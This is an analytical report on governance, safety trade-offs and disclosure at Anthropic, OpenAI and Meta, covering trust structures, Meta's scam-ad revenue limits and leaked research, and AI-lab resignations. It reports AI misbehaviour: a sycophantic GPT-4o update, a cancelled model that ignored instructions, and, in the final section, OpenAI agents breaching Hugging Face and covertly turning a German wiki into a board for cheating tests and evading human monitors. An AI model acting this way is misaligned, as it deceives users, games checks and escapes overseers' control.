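The trust is also better protected against trustees who cost shareholders money than against trustees who neglect safety, because only the company and long-standing large shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. They might well sue trustees who damage the business, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let the company release an unsafe but profitable model.

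Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026 its four members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They can judge whether managers are being honest with them but may need outside help to judge whether a new model is safe.

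### The contrast with Meta

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, which protects him from takeovers and hostile elections at least as well as the Anthropic founders' share of votes protects them. He could use that freedom to make Instagram safer at shareholders' expense, within the wide limits of the business judgment rule. But he has no duty to do so, and nobody else at Meta can make him. Founder control alone means that the company follows one person's preferences instead of those of thousands of shareholders.

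| | Who chooses most directors? | What must directors do about harm to the public? | Who can sue for failing to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | Zuckerberg | Consider it only for its effect on Meta | Shareholders, for Meta's benefit |
| **OpenAI before October 2025** | The nonprofit's own directors | Put the charitable mission first | The nonprofit's directors and the attorney general |
| **OpenAI since October 2025** | The OpenAI Foundation | On safety matters, consider only the mission | The attorneys general, over the agreed conditions |
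| **Anthropic** | The trust | Balance it against profit | Large shareholders |

Public officials can hold OpenAI to its conditions, but most of the people who run its Foundation also run the company. Anthropic's trustees are financially independent of the company, but no public official supervises them.

### Employees, suppliers and rivals at Anthropic

Anthropic's suppliers have a great deal of influence over the company despite having almost no votes. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around the time of the public offering, and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026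 as $16.8 billion. The leases equal about six years of revenue at that rate, and Anthropic has to pay for them even if its directors hold back a model.

However, Anthropic could afford a short delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the offering, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. A quarter with no revenue would cost it about 7% of the combined total. Its suppliers would have more influence over a decision to stay small for years.

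Going public may affect staff in two ways. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Employees who have made a fortune can more easily quit on principle or support a costly pause. Those who keep most of their shares can now see every day how a safety decision affects the price.

None of Anthropic's share classes protects it from competitors. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. An independent trustee who accepts that reasoning might approve the same fast schedule as a greedy shareholder, believing that a more careless lab would otherwise win.

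In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the dangers to everyone else. That is partly because the law requires such filings to inform investors. Mowshowitz makes the more worrying criticism that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

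Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the public benefit duty might put some investors off. But Anthropic later raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors may believe safety is good for business, or they may expect the duty to cost them little.

### The reply, and what would test it

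Defenders of these structures can accept most of the superstakeholder argument. An ordinary company also depends on its staff and suppliers, but it has shareholders pressing for profit too. Removing the pressure from shareholders helps even if the pressure from staff and suppliers remains. Employees also don't always push for profit. By August 2026, several OpenAI researchers had given up well-paid jobs over safety.

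Evidence from Europe, where charitable foundations control a number of large companies, is also somewhat encouraging. Research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites, found that these companies do fairly well financially. Keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers helps stop the managers' profit motive from taking over. OpenAI's boards overlap, so they are not fully separate in this way. The companies also do better when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. Anthropic's one-year terms may make that harder for its trustees, although they can serve again. Most of the European foundations have never had to decide whether to withhold their company's best product while a rival sold something similar.

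Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in the ABC News article, that the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Such a case would be evidence about the legal structure only if managers also opposed the safety measure and no law or major customer demanded it. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't qualify, because businesses would not have wanted a model that ignored instructions. Its August 2026 pause was more expensive, but it would count only if the safety committee had imposed it against managers' wishes.

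The legal structures would count as protecting the safety mission if Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee insisted on an expensive launch delay, got it, and still had their powers a year later. They would count as failing if managers launched anyway, or if shareholders and staff then rewrote Anthropic's trust.

A lack of open conflict is harder to interpret. Suppose a trust with real power would publicly overrule managers about once in ten years. The chance that it would not do so in any three-year period is still 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 100% for a powerless trust. Three quiet years are therefore only weak evidence that a trust is powerless. Managers may also have dropped risky plans because they expected the trustees to object. Outsiders could learn much more if the trust and the safety committee had to publish every serious disagreement with management, including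 the ones they lost.

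## Who decides when safety costs revenue or delays a launch

Companies rarely publish the disagreements their safety staff lose, so outsiders mostly learn about them from leaked documents and people who have quit. Some of the most detailed documents concern Meta's advertising business. In November and December 2025, Reuters published investigations based on documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written over four years. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the investigations.

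### Meta's revenue guardrail

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion adverts a day that showed clear signs of fraud. In May 2025 safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers worked under a "revenue guardrail", an internal limit on how much revenue the team's actions could cost the company. For the first half of 2025, the limit was 0.15% of Meta's total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious. We have specific revenue guardrails."

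According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that carried a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a well-known brand. If each dollar of scam advertising removed had cost Meta a dollar, the team could have removed adverts worth only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the $135 million guardrail.

The real limit was probably looser, because Meta sells advertising space by auction. When it removes a scammer's advert, the next bidder gets the space and pays something for it. If other advertisers replace a fraction *f* of the lost revenue, the team can remove $135 million ÷ (1 − *f*) of scam advertising:

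| Share of revenue replaced (*f*) | Scam advertising the team could remove | Share of the $3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | $135 million | 4% |
| **50%** | $270 million | 8% |
| **90%** | $1.35 billion | 39% |

To remove all of it, the team would have needed other advertisers to replace more than 96% of the money. Outsiders don't know the true figure, but Meta has told investors that its work against illicit advertising reduces its revenue.

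Some limit on the team makes sense, since a faulty detector could cut off thousands of honest businesses in an afternoon. Meta could have prevented that by capping the number of honest adverts the team blocked by mistake. Its guardrail instead treated revenue from honest and fraudulent advertisers the same. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager's message suggests that the team felt bound by it.

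Meta also expected to pay fines of up to $1 billion over scam adverts, about a seventh of what the higher-risk adverts earned in a year. According to the November document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denies that this was the company's policy. Delaware law doesn't let directors break the law because the profit would exceed the fine, but a platform doesn't necessarily break the law when it shows somebody else's fraudulent advert, so weighing the revenue against the expected penalties may have been legal.

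### How certain Meta had to be

Meta's automated systems banned an advertiser only if they were at least 95% certain that it was committing fraud. A threshold like this implies a judgement about two kinds of mistake. Let *H* be the harm from keeping a scammer and *L* the loss from banning an honest advertiser. If *p* is the probability of fraud, banning is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *H*).

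The right-hand side equals 95% when *L* is 19 times *H*. So if a ban were Meta's only option, the threshold would make sense only if losing one honest advertiser were as bad as keeping 19 scammers. That would be hard to defend when a single scam can take someone's savings.

Meta instead charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to win an auction, a practice it called "penalty bids". Stone said that testing showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. But Meta collected a higher price from each suspected scammer who still won.

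Meta gave big spenders more chances than small ones. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud until Meta had flagged it at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed open after more than 500 strikes. Fear of banning an honest business can't easily explain this, because 500 strikes are stronger evidence than eight. But a large account runs many more adverts, so the share that drew strikes could be smaller.

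In 2022 Meta classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because such scams might upset advertisers. This supports the claim that advertisers can push a platform towards safety, but their pressure does less to help people who lose money to an unknown fake investment firm.

In October 2024, Meta executives showed Mark Zuckerberg what they called a moderate approach to reducing the problem. They then set targets to lower the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first reduction is hard to reconcile with a 0.15% limit on lost revenue unless Meta expected other advertisers to replace most of the money, or applied the limit to only part of the work. At 2024 revenue, the 5.8% target would still leave about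 $9 billion a year from scams and banned goods.

### The China team

Meta's Chinese business shows what happened when a safety team succeeded. The Chinese government blocks Facebook in China but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to people abroad. Those companies bought more than $18 billion of adverts in 2024, over a tenth of Meta's revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of that money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In April 2024 staff told the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company had to invest significantly "to reduce growing harm".

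Meta set up an anti-fraud team, which cut banned adverts from 19% to 9% of revenue from China in the second half of 2024. The team was then asked to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document from late that year. Meta disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. It also lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese advertising agencies, but restored it after finding that half of the new agencies' advertising broke its rules. By the middle of 2025, banned adverts had risen again to about 16% of revenue from China.

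At 2024 sales, a fall from 19% to 9% would cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year if no other advertisers filled the gaps. That is a little over 1% of its total revenue, more than seven times the 0.15% guardrail. The return to 16% would restore about $1.3 billion a year.

Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg did. Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that he had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including China. Meta believed that China produced about a quarter of all its adverts for scams and banned products, which makes it harder to defend the closure as a way to move staff to a worse problem elsewhere. In February 2025 managers also stopped trying to bring Chinese adverts up to the standard of the rest of the world, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said they were concentrating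 on the highest-risk harms. That explanation is compatible with progress in other countries, but the rise from 9% to 16% suggests that Meta did not redouble its efforts in China.

A smaller decision in May 2025 shows more clearly who had the power. Staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had brought in $28 million in a month from rule-breaking adverts, mostly through agencies that Meta specially protects. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only the worst accounts, which brought in $2.8 million a month from harmful adverts, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

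In an interview for *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Facebook, suggested that if an agency's customers break the rules too often every quarter, "you can just fire your worst-performing customers".

### Meta's figures

Stone called the 10.1% projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. Meta later told Platformer, for *Meta has a scam problem*, that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue, but did not give the correct figure. It also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. Its systems had also blocked or removed 46 million adverts from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

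Platformer compares the 134 million with the 415 million scam adverts that Google removed in 2024. Counts of removals are poor evidence for either side, because a platform that attracts more scams has more to remove. The fall in user reports is better evidence, but people may stop reporting when the platform doesn't act. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudulent messages. A better measure would be the percentage of adverts shown to users that are scams, but no platform publishes it.

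### Facebook's ranking decision in 2020

Engagement can limit a safety team much as revenue can. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, a reshare without comment five, and a long comment 30. A holiday photograph with 100 likes would score 100, while a post that started an argument with ten long comments would score 300. The system also gave a post credit for the reactions it would probably get after a long chain of reshares. Zuckerberg cited the MSI change to News Feed in Facebook's defence in 2021.

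Facebook's own researchers found that its ranking system rewarded outrage and that posts with long reshare chains were more likely to be false. In spring 2020 the company stopped boosting posts about health and civic matters for reshares, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed removing the boost more widely. In notes that Frances Haugen leaked to The Wall Street Journal, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", referring to "meaningful social interactions", Facebook's measure of engagement.

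On this account, Zuckerberg set a condition unrelated to how much false content the change would stop. He may have believed MSI measured something good for users, since Facebook had introduced it to encourage contact between friends. But by 2020 his staff had told him about the side effects.

Safety staff won a related argument that same year. They had warned for years that Facebook gave too much weight to the angry-face reaction, and in September 2020 the company cut its weight to zero. The Washington Post, which also used Haugen's documents, reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook made this change only after a long delay, and it refused a wider one that might have lowered its main metric. A company vice-president told the Journal that people will exploit any ranking system and that Facebook had an integrity team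 to deal with this. In August 2021 Facebook said it would expand tests that gave comments and shares less weight for political posts.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

AI labs also have to decide whether to release a model when its metrics are good but a colleague is worried about it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and the model started to flatter users, praise bad ideas, and encourage anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Sam Altman admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

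OpenAI explained the decision in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*:

1. Engineers trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.
2. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery.
3. A small group of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
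4. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
5. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers at OpenAI were vaguely uneasy about the model, while the people in favour of launching it had numbers on whether people liked it. A model that people like is close to what OpenAI sells, but people often like flattery that is bad for them. A conflict of interest can therefore affect a launch through the choice of what to measure, without anyone being greedy and long before an executive overrules anyone.

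OpenAI reversed the decision quickly, partly because millions of customers could see the problem for themselves. It also promised to block future launches over a model's behaviour even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits that promise, though the cancellation also suited customers.

### Computing power for Superalignment

A company can also restrict a safety team without rejecting any of its advice. In 2023 Meta was spending so heavily on virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and "keep the lights on". That July OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

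The promise was less generous than it sounds, because labs add computing power quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and tripled its total every year, a team that got 20 units a year would go from 20% of the total in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth. If the promise meant 20 units spread over all four years, the team would start with 5%.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever never came close to receiving its 20% share of computing power, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". These people had an interest in a bigger budget, and OpenAI has never published figures that would settle the matter. Still, OpenAI had chosen the 20% figure itself, so the team was asking only for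 what the company had offered.

### Resignations

Leike resigned that month, soon after Sutskever. *Sidebar* (2026) quotes him as writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then said that the company would raise its safety work to match the stakes, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and moved its work into other groups.

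Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who quit in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI were left. He described those who left as "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. If 15% of staff leave in a normal year, OpenAI would have lost four or five of the 30, so losing 14 suggests that something was wrong, but it doesn't show what, since rival labs were also recruiting these people. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed around this time that most OpenAI employees seemed content.

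The most widely read resignation came from Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, rather than on a safety team. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

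Coxon's resignation is therefore evidence about the pressure on Anthropic, not about any decision it had made. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon never called the labs' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful AI. He also left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, though he still owned some OpenAI shares. Giving up that money is a reason to believe he was sincere, but not that his forecast is accurate.

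Anthropic's response was unusual because senior people largely agreed with Jacob Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger and that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superhuman AI. Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei still wanted to continue training models at a controlled pace, while Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making them more capable might be necessary. The same article reports that the company told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". ABC7 New York's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

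Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In a letter quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same thing in himself and throughout society, so he may have meant something broader than commercial pressure.

Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's launch safety reports until he quit, was better placed to observe launches than Coxon was. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he describes the problem as a culture of sprinting from launch to launch rather than a missing rule. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson left soon after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection. If Robinson is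 right, safety staff may have too little time to form objections, so a list of overruled objections would make OpenAI look safer than it is.

### What leaks and resignations can prove

People who leak documents choose the ones that alarm them. Suppose two platforms each make 500 decisions a year about expensive safety proposals, and one wrongly rejects 25 proposals while the other wrongly rejects 250. If an employee at each leaks the 20 worst decisions, readers will see 20 bad decisions from each platform and won't be able to tell which one is more careful.

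Meta's statement that the documents give "a selective view" is therefore a fair warning about the individual stories. It is a weaker answer to the guardrail, the 95% threshold and the revenue targets, because those rules and plans affected many decisions, including ones that nobody leaked. Meta could have addressed these by publishing the rest of its rules or its revised estimate of scam revenue.

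Evidence from resignations is biased in a different way. Employees who think their company is careful have little reason to announce it, and people who think it reckless may never have joined. Staff who own shares also have a financial reason to stay and keep quiet, so the public may hear from too few critics as well as too few satisfied employees.

Executives are also sometimes right to overrule a safety team. A team gets blamed for the scams it misses but rarely for the honest shops whose adverts it blocks, so it may be too cautious. Suppose a lab's safety staff want to delay a model for three months because it has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and the delay would remove the risk. The delay would prevent an expected $50 million of harm. If customers would lose $200 million of benefits by waiting, an executive would be right to refuse. There would still be a 10% chance of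 the harm happening, and a leaked memo would then make the executive appear to have ignored a warning.

The evidence from Meta is still strong on the narrower question of who decides. In the May 2025 case, safety staff wanted to consult the growth team before closing accounts they already believed were overwhelmingly running banned adverts. The evidence on AI labs is thinner. It includes one launch that OpenAI admits was a mistake, a disputed budget and several people's reports of pressure, but no rule comparable to the guardrail.

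### A fair sample of decisions

For a fair sample, someone outside the company would draw cases at random from all the proposals safety staff made over, say, two years that would have cost the company money or delayed a launch. They would collect what the decision-makers knew at the time, including the estimated harm and the cost, along with who made the decision and the reasons they gave. Reviewers would judge each case before learning how it turned out, so that they would not mistake an unlucky decision for a bad one.

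The reviewers would then pick out the proposals worth more to society than they cost and count how many the company rejected. If the company had rejected 60 of a random sample of 200 such proposals, the true rejection rate would probably be between 24% and 36%, which is precise enough to tell the careful platform from the careless one.

A high rejection rate for safety proposals could come from incompetence as well as from a conflict of interest. Reviewers could distinguish the two by comparing proposals with the same net benefit to society but different costs to the company. For example, one measure might prevent $55 million of harm and cost the company $5 million, while another prevents $150 million and costs $100 million. Both leave society $50 million better off. A company that regularly approves the first kind and rejects the second is giving its own costs more weight than harm to the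 public, while a disorganised company should reject both about equally often.

The sample would also have to include ideas that staff dropped before proposing them. In the May 2025 case, the enforcement team asked to close accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month, out of $28 million. If Meta's managers approved the request, a register of formal proposals would record one success for the safety team but omit the other $25.2 million a month, because nobody had proposed to stop it.

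## How legal and political risk affects what companies study and disclose

Reviewers who sampled a company's decisions could judge only the evidence that its staff had collected and kept. Companies know that courts, legislators and journalists may later read that evidence. In the earlier example, a platform that studied a harm was left $30 million worse off, because the study let victims make it pay for a larger share of the harm.

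In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, in a stage called discovery. If a researcher wrote on a slide that a product harms teenagers, the slide can help prove both that it does and that managers knew. If someone leaks the slide, it may also give legislators a reason to write a law. A company can reduce these risks by not measuring the harm, having lawyers supervise the research, or keeping the results private.

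### What lawyers can keep private

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. It exists so that people will tell their lawyers the truth. If a company couldn't ask its lawyers frankly whether its product broke the law, it would be less likely to find out.

Attorney-client privilege protects what a company's employees and lawyers say to each other when seeking or giving legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Suppose a researcher at SnickSnack, the imaginary social media company, finds that 8% of teenage users get messages from strangers asking for photographs. If she asks a company lawyer whether the law requires a report, her question is privileged, but the 8% figure isn't, and a victim's lawyer can ask her about it under oath. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary email to product managers doesn't make the email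 privileged either. But getting the study can still take years, because the victim's lawyer first has to suspect that it exists, and may then have to persuade a judge that its main purpose wasn't legal advice.

The crime-fraud exception removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. A company can keep secret a lawyer's advice about whether its past conduct was illegal, but not a request for help deceiving customers in the future. The exception can apply without a conviction, even if the lawyer knew nothing about the plan. A judge can read the disputed documents in private before deciding whether it applies.

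In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, DC, applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege to Meta in a lawsuit by the District's attorney general over harm to teenagers. She found that company lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "button up" findings in order to limit Meta's liability. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings. Such a ruling needs much less proof than a verdict, so it doesn't establish that Meta committed fraud.

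### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

A month earlier, The Washington Post had reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about legal supervision of research. They said that Meta tightened its rules for studying sensitive subjects, including children, within weeks of Frances Haugen's leak in 2021. Researchers could lower the risk of such studies by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications, or by writing vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal".

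One of the four, Jason Sattizahn, had studied users of Meta's virtual reality headsets. He described an interview with a German family in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the recording and the written record deleted. He and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025.

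Meta said the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a "predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The complaint was about what researchers could ask and write down, so the number of studies doesn't rebut it. The privacy argument is stronger, but even if the law required Meta to delete the recording, an anonymous note that a child had been propositioned would have preserved the warning. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone wrote such a note.

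### The halted study of leaving Facebook

In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen worked on a study, Project Mercury, in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta then ended the project, according to filings in a lawsuit by American school districts that Reuters reported on in November 2025. Internally, the company blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared silence about it to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

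The plaintiffs chose these quotations, and Meta's objection is partly valid. People know when they have left Facebook, so those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But nearly every experiment of this kind has that problem, and a company that wanted the answer could have run a larger and longer experiment.

Meta helped with such an experiment that same year. The economist Hunt Allcott and a large team paid people to leave Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their paper, published in 2025, found that leaving improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. So Meta didn't suppress all research on the question, and the harm it was accused of hiding may have been small for the average adult. But the effects could still have been large for a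 few people, and the school districts are suing over harm to children, not adults.

### A playbook for regulators

Meta measured scam adverts in great detail. Its documents also show staff trying to influence what regulators could measure, as Reuters reported in a December 2025 investigation that Carrier Management reprinted.

In 2024 many investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements had angered Japanese regulators, and Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that the regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Staff found the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most when looking for scams, repeatedly ran those searches, and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. Eventually they went days without finding any. A prominent legislator praised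 the improvement, and Japan did not require verification.

Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. Meta did remove them from both, but the removals could still mislead regulators. For example, if Facebook carried 10,000 scam adverts in a country and the regulators' usual searches returned 600 of them, deleting those 600 would remove every scam the regulators see but only 6% of the total. Meta's documents described the aim as making problem adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

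Meta added the method to what it called a "general global playbook", which it has used in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. The playbook also recommended how to slow down compulsory advertiser verification:

1. A year before the expected regulation, Meta should promise a voluntary scheme and ask for time to let it work.
2. Six months later, it should verify only "new and risky" advertisers.
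3. If the authorities still require verification for everyone, it should keep asking for an extension.

Meta had a large financial incentive to delay verifying advertisers. It estimated that verifying all of them worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Stone denied that Meta tries to stall regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

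Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta rushed to comply. In its tests in markets with compulsory verification, scam adverts immediately fell by as much as 29%, but Meta's systems showed many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries instead. According to one document, "This would go for harm as well." Taiwan's regulators could see scams falling at home but couldn't tell that some had moved elsewhere, because only Meta had that information.

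The threat of regulation nearly led Meta to adopt a safety measure that its own research supported. In late 2024, staff proposed that the company announce a goal of verifying every advertiser, partly to "better negotiate with lawmakers". Meta's leaders postponed the announcement and then cancelled it in 2025. The documents don't include their reasons.

### What OpenAI's staff could say

AI labs have faced fewer lawsuits than platforms, so fewer of their documents are public, and outsiders have relied more on former employees for information. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention the agreement. Anyone who refused could lose the shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

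Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to former employees' shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms later that month and released most former employees from them. An agreement like this can keep people quiet without being enforced, because few people will risk most of their savings on the hope that the company won't enforce it. Signatories also couldn't mention the agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell which former employees were silent because they were satisfied.

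Kokotajlo told Fortune that researchers still at OpenAI who wanted to publish on the risks of very advanced AI felt a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for such AI, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024).

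In December 2025, WIRED reported similar complaints about research on AI's economic effects. One departing economist, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that his team was becoming "a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, dismissed the claims in an internal memo, according to Windows Central. The three accounts are weaker evidence than the Project Mercury filings because none identifies a specific finding that OpenAI ordered someone to remove.

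### When OpenAI disclosed its 2026 incidents

OpenAI quickly disclosed the Hugging Face breach once it knew about it. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it and that it had told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

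Critics at a whistleblower support group complain that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after its victim, Hugging Face, had done so (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). According to the dates OpenAI gave, it could hardly have disclosed the attack sooner. A Reuters report summarised by Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. The delay was a serious monitoring failure, but not concealment.

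Starting in May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German wiki for programmers, turning it into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitors. Independent researchers found the edits in late August. On 4 September, Reuters published their findings (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*), along with a claim from two people familiar with the matter that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet. Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation "false".

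Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after the Reuters story. The company said the industry had no standard for disclosing misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. It treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach and the wiki incident as closer to a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that distinction but notes that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

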